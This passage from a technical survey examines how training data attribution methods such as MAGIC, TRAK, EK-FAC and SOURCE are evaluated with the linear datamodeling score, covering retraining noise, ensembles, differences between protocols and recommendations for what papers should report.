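The other limit is computing time. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 query this is about 15 minutes on an A100, and TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas 2,000 queries would take MAGIC about 500 hours. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by running each one on a weighted combination of queries. With 100 passes for 500 queries, their method, SPELL, scored 0.454 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed, half of MAGIC's score.

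### The Bergson replication

The SOURCE and EK-FAC scores reported earlier came from a GPT-2 test with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. That test was also a replication of MAGIC. Quirke and colleagues matched the published settings except for the batch size, which Ilyas and Engstrom had not specified, and a sensitive constant in the Adam optimizer.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
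| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

TrackStar is an influence-function method for very large training sets. It compresses the gradients heavily, which probably explains its lower score.

MAGIC's result is almost certainly a single-run score. With fresh seeds and one run per subset, the ceiling for the median WikiText-2 query was about 0.85 at α = 0.5, and it would be lower with less data removed. The table therefore shows that MAGIC predicts a given run almost perfectly, but not that it would beat SOURCE by the same margin at predicting the average over runs. SOURCE replaces the details of the run with statistical averages over segments of training, so this test lowers its score for omitting information that counts as noise in the usual LDS.

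EK-FAC's score also depends heavily on the protocol. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 for it, also with GPT-2 and WikiText, by averaging attribution scores over ten models and outputs over five runs per subset. Their fine-tuning settings differed too, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.257 and 0.464 comes from the averaging.

### When single-run prediction fails

With a fixed seed, the training set determines the output, but a derivative may not predict how the output changes when the training set does. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps, treat the result as the starting point, and attribute only the training that follows. This leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

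Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MathaMAGICal*, when they trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10^52, which is beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, and 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each of these values was computed from 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderately good score.

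Attribution scored much higher over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started a 152-million-parameter model from four saved checkpoints, attributed only the next 100 steps, and retrained on 48 subsets for each. The median LDS over eight queries was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, a 400-step stretch scored −0.08, but the batch size changed as well as the length.

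The learning rate also matters. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving one example out of one update while keeping the rest of the run the same. For a small network on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between their method's scores and these effects rose from 0.21 to 0.79 when they cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. The formula also has to match the optimizer. With GPT-2 at the same low learning rate, the correlation was 0.84 for a formula for AdamW, the optimizer they had used, and 0.48 for one that assumed plain gradient descent.

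### Predicting the distribution of outputs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to MAGIC. It treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and attribution as predicting how that distribution changes when examples are removed. On this view, the usual LDS tests only how well attribution predicts the distribution's mean.

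The average over runs can miss important effects of removing training data. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. The second point was more influential by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make a network's output more consistent across seeds, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

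A proposed "distributional LDS" ranks subsets by the change in variance or by Wasserstein distance instead of the change in mean. It would require many training runs, because for normally distributed outputs, a variance estimated from five runs has a relative standard error of 71%, and reducing this to 20% takes about 50 runs on each subset. It makes sense when the user cares about consistency between runs, but it can't replace the ordinary score in routine comparisons.

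Their theory also connects the two targets. They prove that if gradient descent settles into a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, the exact derivative through the run converges to the influence-function formula at that minimum, apart from a component that barely affected outputs in their tests. Influence functions would then describe each run separately, even without a unique best set of parameters. The gap between MAGIC's 0.983 and EK-FAC's 0.257 suggests that ordinary fine-tuning runs stop well short of this limit, or that EK-FAC approximates the Hessian too roughly.

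### Which target to use

The single-run target suits questions about a model that already exists, such as why it gave a certain answer or which training examples caused a certain error. It also takes less compute to evaluate, because one retraining per subset is enough, and it is a stricter test of whether a method's mathematics is right. But it requires the original data order and intermediate checkpoints. If a public model is released only as final weights, users can apply this target to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

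The average over runs is the better target for decisions about future training. Someone choosing which data to buy, filter or keep will train a new model, so an effect that appears with only one seed is of no use to them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations between runs were only −0.01 to 0.09. Broader patterns did recur, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run.

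Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-run method could also predict the average over runs if its predictions were averaged over many seeds, while a perfect predictor of the average need not predict any one run. They are right, but single-run scores are still not a substitute for the usual LDS, because the averaging multiplies an already large amount of compute and MAGIC is accurate only for small removals.

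An evaluator chooses between the targets, perhaps without noticing, when deciding how to seed the retrainings. If every subset gets fresh seeds, the target is the expected output. If all subsets share one seed, the target is the run with that seed. If they share the same five seeds, the target is the average of those five runs, which is closer to the expected output. Of the three banks that Vary and colleagues used to measure λ, only the WikiText-2 bank shares seeds across subsets.

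Sharing seeds makes little difference to the expected score of a method whose own models used other seeds, because the method still cannot predict b(S, r). But if the attributed model used one of the evaluation seeds, its attribution scores can capture part of b(S, r), which raises the LDS. The LDS can then exceed the ceiling calculated for independent seeds even when the code is correct.

### Noise in the attribution scores

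Attribution methods have random variation of their own, so two runs of the same method give different scores for the same training example. Influence functions and SOURCE depend on which trained model they start from, EK-FAC also samples labels to estimate curvature, and TRAK compresses gradients with a random projection.

The usual remedy is an attribution ensemble, in which one runs the method E times on independently trained models and averages the scores. If G is the prediction that an infinitely large ensemble would make, the method's noise-to-signal ratio is

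c = variance of one run's deviation from G across subsets / variance of G across subsets

This noise lowers the correlation in the same way as seed noise in the retrained outputs, so the expected Pearson correlation is approximately

Pearson(G, F) / √(1 + c/E)

With R retrainings per subset, one also divides by √(1 + λ/R).

Although the two kinds of noise are symmetric, they should be treated differently. Correcting for λ removes a flaw in the evaluation and leaves the attribution scores unchanged. Correcting for c estimates the LDS of scores that the user could get only by running the method more times. A method that people will run once should therefore be judged by its single-run LDS, and the formula is best used to predict the LDS of a larger ensemble.

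### Forecasting a larger ensemble

Vary and colleagues estimate c from a few members. For each pair, they take half the variance across subsets of the difference between the two members' predictions. The signal cancels in the difference, so the average over pairs estimates the noise variance. Subtracting the noise left in the ensemble average from its total variance gives the signal variance. The forecast from K members to E members is then

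score(E) = score(K) · √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

They apply it on the Pearson scale and convert the result to Spearman.

If there are two members and their predictions have the same variance and a correlation of r across subsets, c is 1/r − 1. Estimating c doesn't require retrained outputs or even subsets, because r equals the correlation between the two members' lists of scores, just as for the fitted datamodel's weights.

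To test the forecasts, Vary and colleagues used half of the retraining seeds to make them and the other half to measure the LDS of larger ensembles. Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, except for TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, which was so noisy that they needed five members to estimate c reliably. The ensembles went up to 30 members for EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 but only 10 on WikiText-2, so forecasts for much larger ones are less certain. A particular set of members may also do somewhat better or worse than the forecast, which describes a typical ensemble.

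The formula also shows how hard it can be to turn single-run scores into scores for the average. If MAGIC's scores for two seeds had a correlation of 0.09, the highest that Lee and colleagues found, c would be about 10, and reaching 90% of the infinite-ensemble score would take more than 40 runs. On the single-run target, averaging can reduce accuracy because it removes the details that made MAGIC's scores accurate for that run.

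### Comparing methods at equal cost

Suppose method A scores 0.20 with one member and has c = 0.5, while method B scores 0.15 and has c = 3. The formula gives these scores as the ensembles grow:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.245 |
| Method B | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 0.300 |

A is better with one or two members, and B is better from five on. A paper that compared one member of A with ten of B would make B look much better, and comparing ten of A with one of B would favour A even more misleadingly. A fair comparison uses the same number of members or, if one method needs more compute per member, the same total compute. If each member of B took five times as much compute as one of A, 4 members of B would score lower (0.227) than 20 of A (0.242), but 20 members of B would score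 higher than 100 of A.

The computing time for an ensemble has to include training the extra models. On CIFAR-2, *dattri* reports 37 seconds for TRAK with one model and 1,549 seconds with 50, less than the 2,250 seconds for TracIn with ten checkpoints. But the benchmark supplies the 50 trained models. Someone starting with a single model would have to train the other 49, which could easily take longer than computing the scores. The size of a TRAK ensemble is also ambiguous, because each member can combine several models, so an ensemble of five members with ten models each uses 50 models.

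Error bars usually cover only part of the variation. Besides the earlier test with five new sets of subsets, *dattri* includes one that keeps the subsets fixed and applies the attribution method to models trained with five different seeds. For a small network on handwritten digits and for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, both sets of error bars are small, except for methods that score close to zero. But the bars are standard errors of the mean over five repetitions, so the standard deviation of individual scores is about 2.2 times as large.

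Attribution scores can be unstable even when the LDS has small error bars over model seeds. The scores from two runs of method B would have a correlation of only 0.25, yet both runs could have an LDS close to 0.15. A reader who wants to rely on the ranking of individual examples needs c, or the correlation between two runs' scores, as well as the LDS.

Anyone publishing an LDS should report the number of members, the number of models per member, and the total compute, including training. They should also say whether all subsets were retrained with the same seeds and whether the attributed model used one of those seeds.

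## Reading and comparing published scores

The same attribution scores can get quite different LDS values under different protocols. TRAK's LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 would have been about 0.17 with one training run per subset instead of five. Comparing two published scores therefore requires comparing their protocols first.

### How protocols differ

Many evaluations start from the protocol of Park and colleagues and change some of its settings. Bae and colleagues kept the 100 subsets but varied the number of seeds. Four other papers apply the LDS to a wider range of models:

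- Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, trace images back to the training data of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps.
- Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, train slightly perturbed copies of a model and measure how closely the losses on a training example and on the query vary together across the copies.
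- Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the stored gradients that influence functions need, so that the method can run on models with up to 70 billion parameters.
- Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, study reinforcement learning, in which a policy (a network that chooses actions) learns from records of its own attempts, called rollouts.

| Source | α | Subsets (M) | Seeds (R) | Queries (Q) | Output |
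|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | Log-odds margin |
| Bae and colleagues | Mainly 0.5 | 100 | 5 to 100 | Up to 2,000 | Depends on the task |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | 64 | 3 | – | Training loss |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.5 | 2,000 | – | 10,000 | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | 100 | – | 487 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | – | 100, of 4,096 rollout records | – | – | Surrogate for the policy's return |

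A dash marks a setting that readers have to look for in a paper's appendices. The appendices to Pan and colleagues' paper give neither the number of seeds nor the output.

The number of subsets has the least effect on the expected score. Increasing it from 64 to 2,000 would raise the expected score by less than 2%, though it would make the score more precise. The number of seeds matters more on noisy tasks. With CIFAR-10's median λ, retraining noise reduces a correlation to 0.68 times its noise-free value with three seeds and 0.77 times with five.

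The choice of queries can matter just as much. Zheng and colleagues evaluated TRAK on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-2. TRAK scored 0.224 with held-out photographs as queries and 0.155 with images the model had generated. Their own variant, D-TRAK, fell from 0.324 to 0.239. The lower scores are the relevant ones for crediting artists for generated images, because they were measured on generated images.

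Retraining also means something different in reinforcement learning, because removing rollout records changes the policy, which then collects different data in the next round. Liu and colleagues account for this by collecting new rollouts after each removal. Their method scored 0.192 on a simulated four-legged robot and 0.218 on a simulated running robot. A simpler version that ignores the change in later data scored 0.191 and 0.218, so they conclude that the effect is small. But the test covers only two consecutive rounds, and random attribution scores got −0.031 and −0.063, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

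### Scores from 2023 and since

Park and colleagues published the first set of scores. The number of trained models that each method used is in brackets.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Linear datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | – | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
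| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They show that TRAK reached a given accuracy with far less compute than datamodels. On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one A100, compared with 2,500 minutes for the datamodels. Datamodels can overtake TRAK when fitted to more networks, so the scores do not show that TRAK is better at every compute budget.

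The influence-function column is weak evidence of how influence functions perform in general, because Park and colleagues used gradients for the last layer only. Including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. EK-FAC covers many more layers and does much better. On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues found that EK-FAC scored about the same as DAUNCE, which scored 0.130.

TRAK's score on CIFAR-10 varies with its settings. In other experiments by Park and colleagues, TRAK with 100 models scored 0.308 when they compressed each gradient to 1,000 numbers and 0.355 with 4,000 numbers. Using 20 checkpoints from each of five training runs, instead of 100 separate runs, gave 0.329. Stopping every run after one epoch gave only 0.100.

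DAUNCE's 0.130 is one of the few recent scores on CIFAR-10, but it isn't directly comparable to TRAK's 0.271. Pan and colleagues attribute one model without an ensemble, whereas the TRAK score averages over 20. They also don't say how many seeds they used per subset. If they used five, the comparable figure is 0.130, but if they used one, the same attribution scores would get about 0.21 with five seeds. Their method trains 200 perturbed copies of the model, each for one epoch on 30% of the data. That is as much training as five of the runs behind TRAK, which each made 24 passes over half of the data. MAGIC's 0.96 on CIFAR-10 is a single-run score with 1% of the data removed, so it isn't comparable to either.

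There are more recent scores for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC alone has three:

- 0.257 in the Bergson test, which had 50 queries and almost certainly used a single-run target.
- 0.394 from Li and colleagues, on WikiText-103, with about 230,000 training sequences.
- 0.464 from Vary and colleagues, on WikiText-2, with 4,656 training chunks, ten attributed models and five seeds per subset.

The last score is within 0.004 of the 0.468 ± 0.015 that earlier work reported for the same setup. Changing the protocol and the dataset moved the score by up to 0.2, so a new method that scored 0.40 on "GPT-2 and WikiText" could be far ahead of EK-FAC or well behind it, depending on the protocol and dataset used.

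Comparisons within one paper are safer, but settings still matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues reported scores of 0.343 for LoRIF, 0.312 for LoGRA (an earlier method that compresses gradients by random projection), and 0.262 for TrackStar. Cutting LoGRA's storage from 575 to 36 gibibytes lowered its score to 0.137. EK-FAC had the highest score but took 20 hours to answer the 487 queries, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF.

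The 95% intervals for LoRIF and LoGRA, each ±0.012, don't overlap. But Li and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling queries, so they show only how much the scores would vary with another sample of queries. The intervals leave out the error that both scores share from the random draw of subsets, so confirming the difference would require a bootstrap over subsets.

### TRAK's score without retraining noise

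A score of 0.271 looks poor next to a maximum of 1. Part of the shortfall comes from retraining noise, which we can estimate from CIFAR-10's five-seed ceiling of 0.77 in three steps:

1. Convert the Spearman correlation to Pearson: 2 · sin(π × 0.271/6) = 0.283.
2. Divide by the ceiling: 0.283/0.770 = 0.367.
3. Convert back to Spearman: (6/π) · arcsin(0.367/2) = 0.353.

Without retraining noise, TRAK's score would be about 0.35. The gap between its score and a perfect score of 1 would shrink from 0.73 to 0.65, so noise explains only about a ninth of the original gap. Squaring the Pearson value of 0.367 gives 0.13, so TRAK's predictions account for roughly 13% of the variance in a typical query's expected output.

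The rest of the gap comes from interactions between training examples and from errors in the attribution scores. Errors must explain part of it, because the 100-model version of TRAK is also additive and scored 0.355. If the evaluation was otherwise the same, removing retraining noise would raise that score to 0.46, so at least 0.11 of the remaining gap was due to errors in the attribution scores.

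The estimate of 0.35 depends on the noise that Vary and colleagues measured in their CIFAR-10 networks. They followed the same training recipe, so λ should apply here too. Using the median λ for all queries is a bigger approximation. If the average ceiling were 0.70 instead of 0.77, the adjusted score would be 0.39, which is still a small correction.

The same calculation raises TRAK's score on QNLI only from 0.416 to 0.424, so the difference between the two tasks falls from 0.145 to 0.07. About half of TRAK's apparent advantage on QNLI arises because fine-tuned BERT models vary less between seeds than image classifiers trained from scratch.

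Working forwards from the noise-free value gives the score that the same TRAK attributions would be expected to get under other protocols on CIFAR-10.

| Change from the published protocol | Expected LDS |
|---|---|
| None (100 subsets, five seeds, α = 0.5) | 0.27 |
| One seed | 0.17 |
| Three seeds | 0.24 |
| Twenty seeds | 0.33 |
| Unlimited seeds | 0.35 |
| Ten subsets | 0.25 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.21 |

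The last row assumes that α changes only signal strength. A new method that scored 0.24 with three seeds would perform as well as TRAK, although its published score would be lower.

### Why linear datamodels have scores of both 0.99 and 0.199

Ilyas and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.99 for linear datamodels on CIFAR-10, while Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.199 for the same method. Both numbers can be right, because the evaluations differ in three ways.

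| | Ilyas and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used to fit the datamodels | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Seeds per evaluation subset | 100 | 5 |
| Correlation | Pearson, pooled over queries | Spearman, per query, then averaged |
| Result | Above 0.99 | 0.199 |

The number of fitted networks affects how accurate the weights are. Suppose that the output were exactly additive and that we estimated each weight by an empirical influence. With m networks and n training examples, the correlation between the estimated and true weights would be about

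1 / √(1 + n(1 + λ)/m)

For CIFAR-10, this is 0.15 with 5,000 networks and 0.76 with 300,000. After including five-seed noise and converting to Spearman, the LDS would be 0.11 and 0.57. The penalized regression makes better use of the data, so its actual score with 5,000 networks was 0.199 rather than 0.11. But 5,000 networks are still very few for estimating 50,000 weights.

The number of seeds has a smaller effect. Averaging over 100 seeds instead of five raises the ceiling for the median query from 0.77 to 0.98.

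Pooling makes a value as high as 0.99 easy to reach. In the earlier example, average margins have a standard deviation of 5 across queries, and each query's margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 across subsets. A datamodel that gets every query's average right but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the outputs within each query would have a pooled correlation of 0.995, if its predictions were scaled as a regression would scale them. Raising the correlation within queries to 0.6 would raise the pooled correlation only to 0.997.

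A pooled correlation is therefore almost useless for comparing attribution methods. It is still relevant for predicting the actual margin of any query on any subset, because that task includes knowing which queries are easy. The LDS leaves this out, so 0.199 describes only how well the datamodels predict the effect of changing the training set.

### What a high score leaves untested

The LDS doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so a high score doesn't support a claim such as "removing these photographs would lower the margin by 2".

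In the D-TRAK diffusion experiments, the output was the training loss, which compares the noise the network predicts with the noise actually in the picture. TRAK used gradients of that loss. Zheng and colleagues replaced them with gradients of the squared size of the predicted noise, which ignores the actual noise. They call this change theoretically unjustified, but it raised the LDS from 0.224 to 0.324. D-TRAK's scores order the subsets better than TRAK's, but there is no reason to read them as estimates of how much the loss would change.

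Pan and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. In their theory, the covariance between losses approximates an influence function. Replacing it with a correlation discards how much each loss varies, yet this raised the score from 0.124 to 0.130. A user who needs effect sizes should compare predicted and measured changes directly, after fixing the units.

The few most influential training examples can also have little effect on the score. Suppose the output is additive and ten of 50,000 examples have a weight of 1, while the weights of the others are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The small weights contribute twice as much variance as the ten large ones. A method that got all the small weights right but gave the ten large ones zero would have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the expected output, compared with 0.58 for a method that got the ten large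 weights right and gave the others zero. The second method is plainly better for someone looking for the main causes of a prediction.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on single examples. In a small GPT-2 task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated each removal with 50 pairs of seeds. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects averaged 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. Reassuringly, the two methods rank in the same order in their LDS results. But they chose the 50 examples at random, so the test is more informative about ordinary examples than about the most influential ones.

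For larger models, they used the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of a query's text rises after one more training step on the examples that a method ranks highest for that query. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the increase was 0.99 percentage points for LoRIF and 0.55 for LoGRA. This score tests the top of the ranking, but it measures the effect of one extra step at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving the examples out of training.

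The effect of removing the highest-scored examples is harder to predict than that of removing a random subset, because choosing the highest scores also selects for overestimates. If scores and true weights are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.37, as for TRAK above, examples whose scores average three standard deviations above the mean would have true weights averaging only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. A random subset avoids this bias because it includes overestimated and underestimated examples equally often. The highest-scored examples may also be near-duplicates, whose combined effect isn't the sum of their individual effects.

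Methods with a high LDS usually do well on chosen removals too. Park and colleagues looked for groups of CIFAR-10 images whose removal makes the network misclassify a query. TRAK with 100 models did this about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. Liu and colleagues used their scores to filter out harmful rollout records, and the policies needed 43% fewer rollouts on average to reach the same performance.

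The method with the highest LDS doesn't always do best in removal tests. SOURCE did best in the CIFAR-10 removal test of Bae and colleagues, although it didn't have the highest LDS there. Results can also depend on how many examples are removed. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 instruction examples and removed those that each method rated most influential. DAUNCE did slightly worse than LoGRA when they removed 5,000 examples and much better when they removed more. If attribution scores will be used to choose data to delete, it's best to test the method on removals of about the intended size.

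An average LDS can hide queries on which a method fails. A score of 0.35 could mean a correlation of 0.35 for every query, or 0.70 for half of them and zero for the rest. The intervals that Li and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of the spread. For EK-FAC, an interval of ±0.013 over 487 queries implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 between queries. Removing sampling error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.09 with 100 subsets, leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.12. If the correlations were roughly normally distributed, most would lie between 0.16 and 0.62, around an average of 0.39.

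Some of this spread probably has little to do with the attribution method. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that TRAK tended to score higher on the queries where datamodels also scored higher, as one would expect if some queries have noisier or less additive outputs than others. Someone using a single attribution still needs to know whether its query is one of the difficult ones, and can't learn this from the average.

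### What a paper should report

Li and Ni recommend deciding what the units, repeated measurements and protocols are before correcting or comparing anything, and naming a winner only when the evidence points the same way under every protocol. For an LDS, the units are subsets and the repeated measurements are training runs. A paper should give:

- The values of α, M, R and Q, the exact model output, and how the authors chose the queries.
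- Whether the subsets share seeds, and whether the attributed model used any of them.
- The number of models and checkpoints behind each attribution, the total compute including training, and the data used to tune the settings.
- The plain score, together with the median λ or the noise ceiling. Any corrected score should appear next to the plain one.
- A confidence interval from resampling subsets and, for a claim that one method is better, an interval for the difference.
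- The spread of the correlations across queries, for example the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
- A direct test of effect sizes or chosen removals, if the paper recommends the method for those uses.
- The list of subsets and the output of every retrained model on every query, so that others can test new methods under the same protocol.
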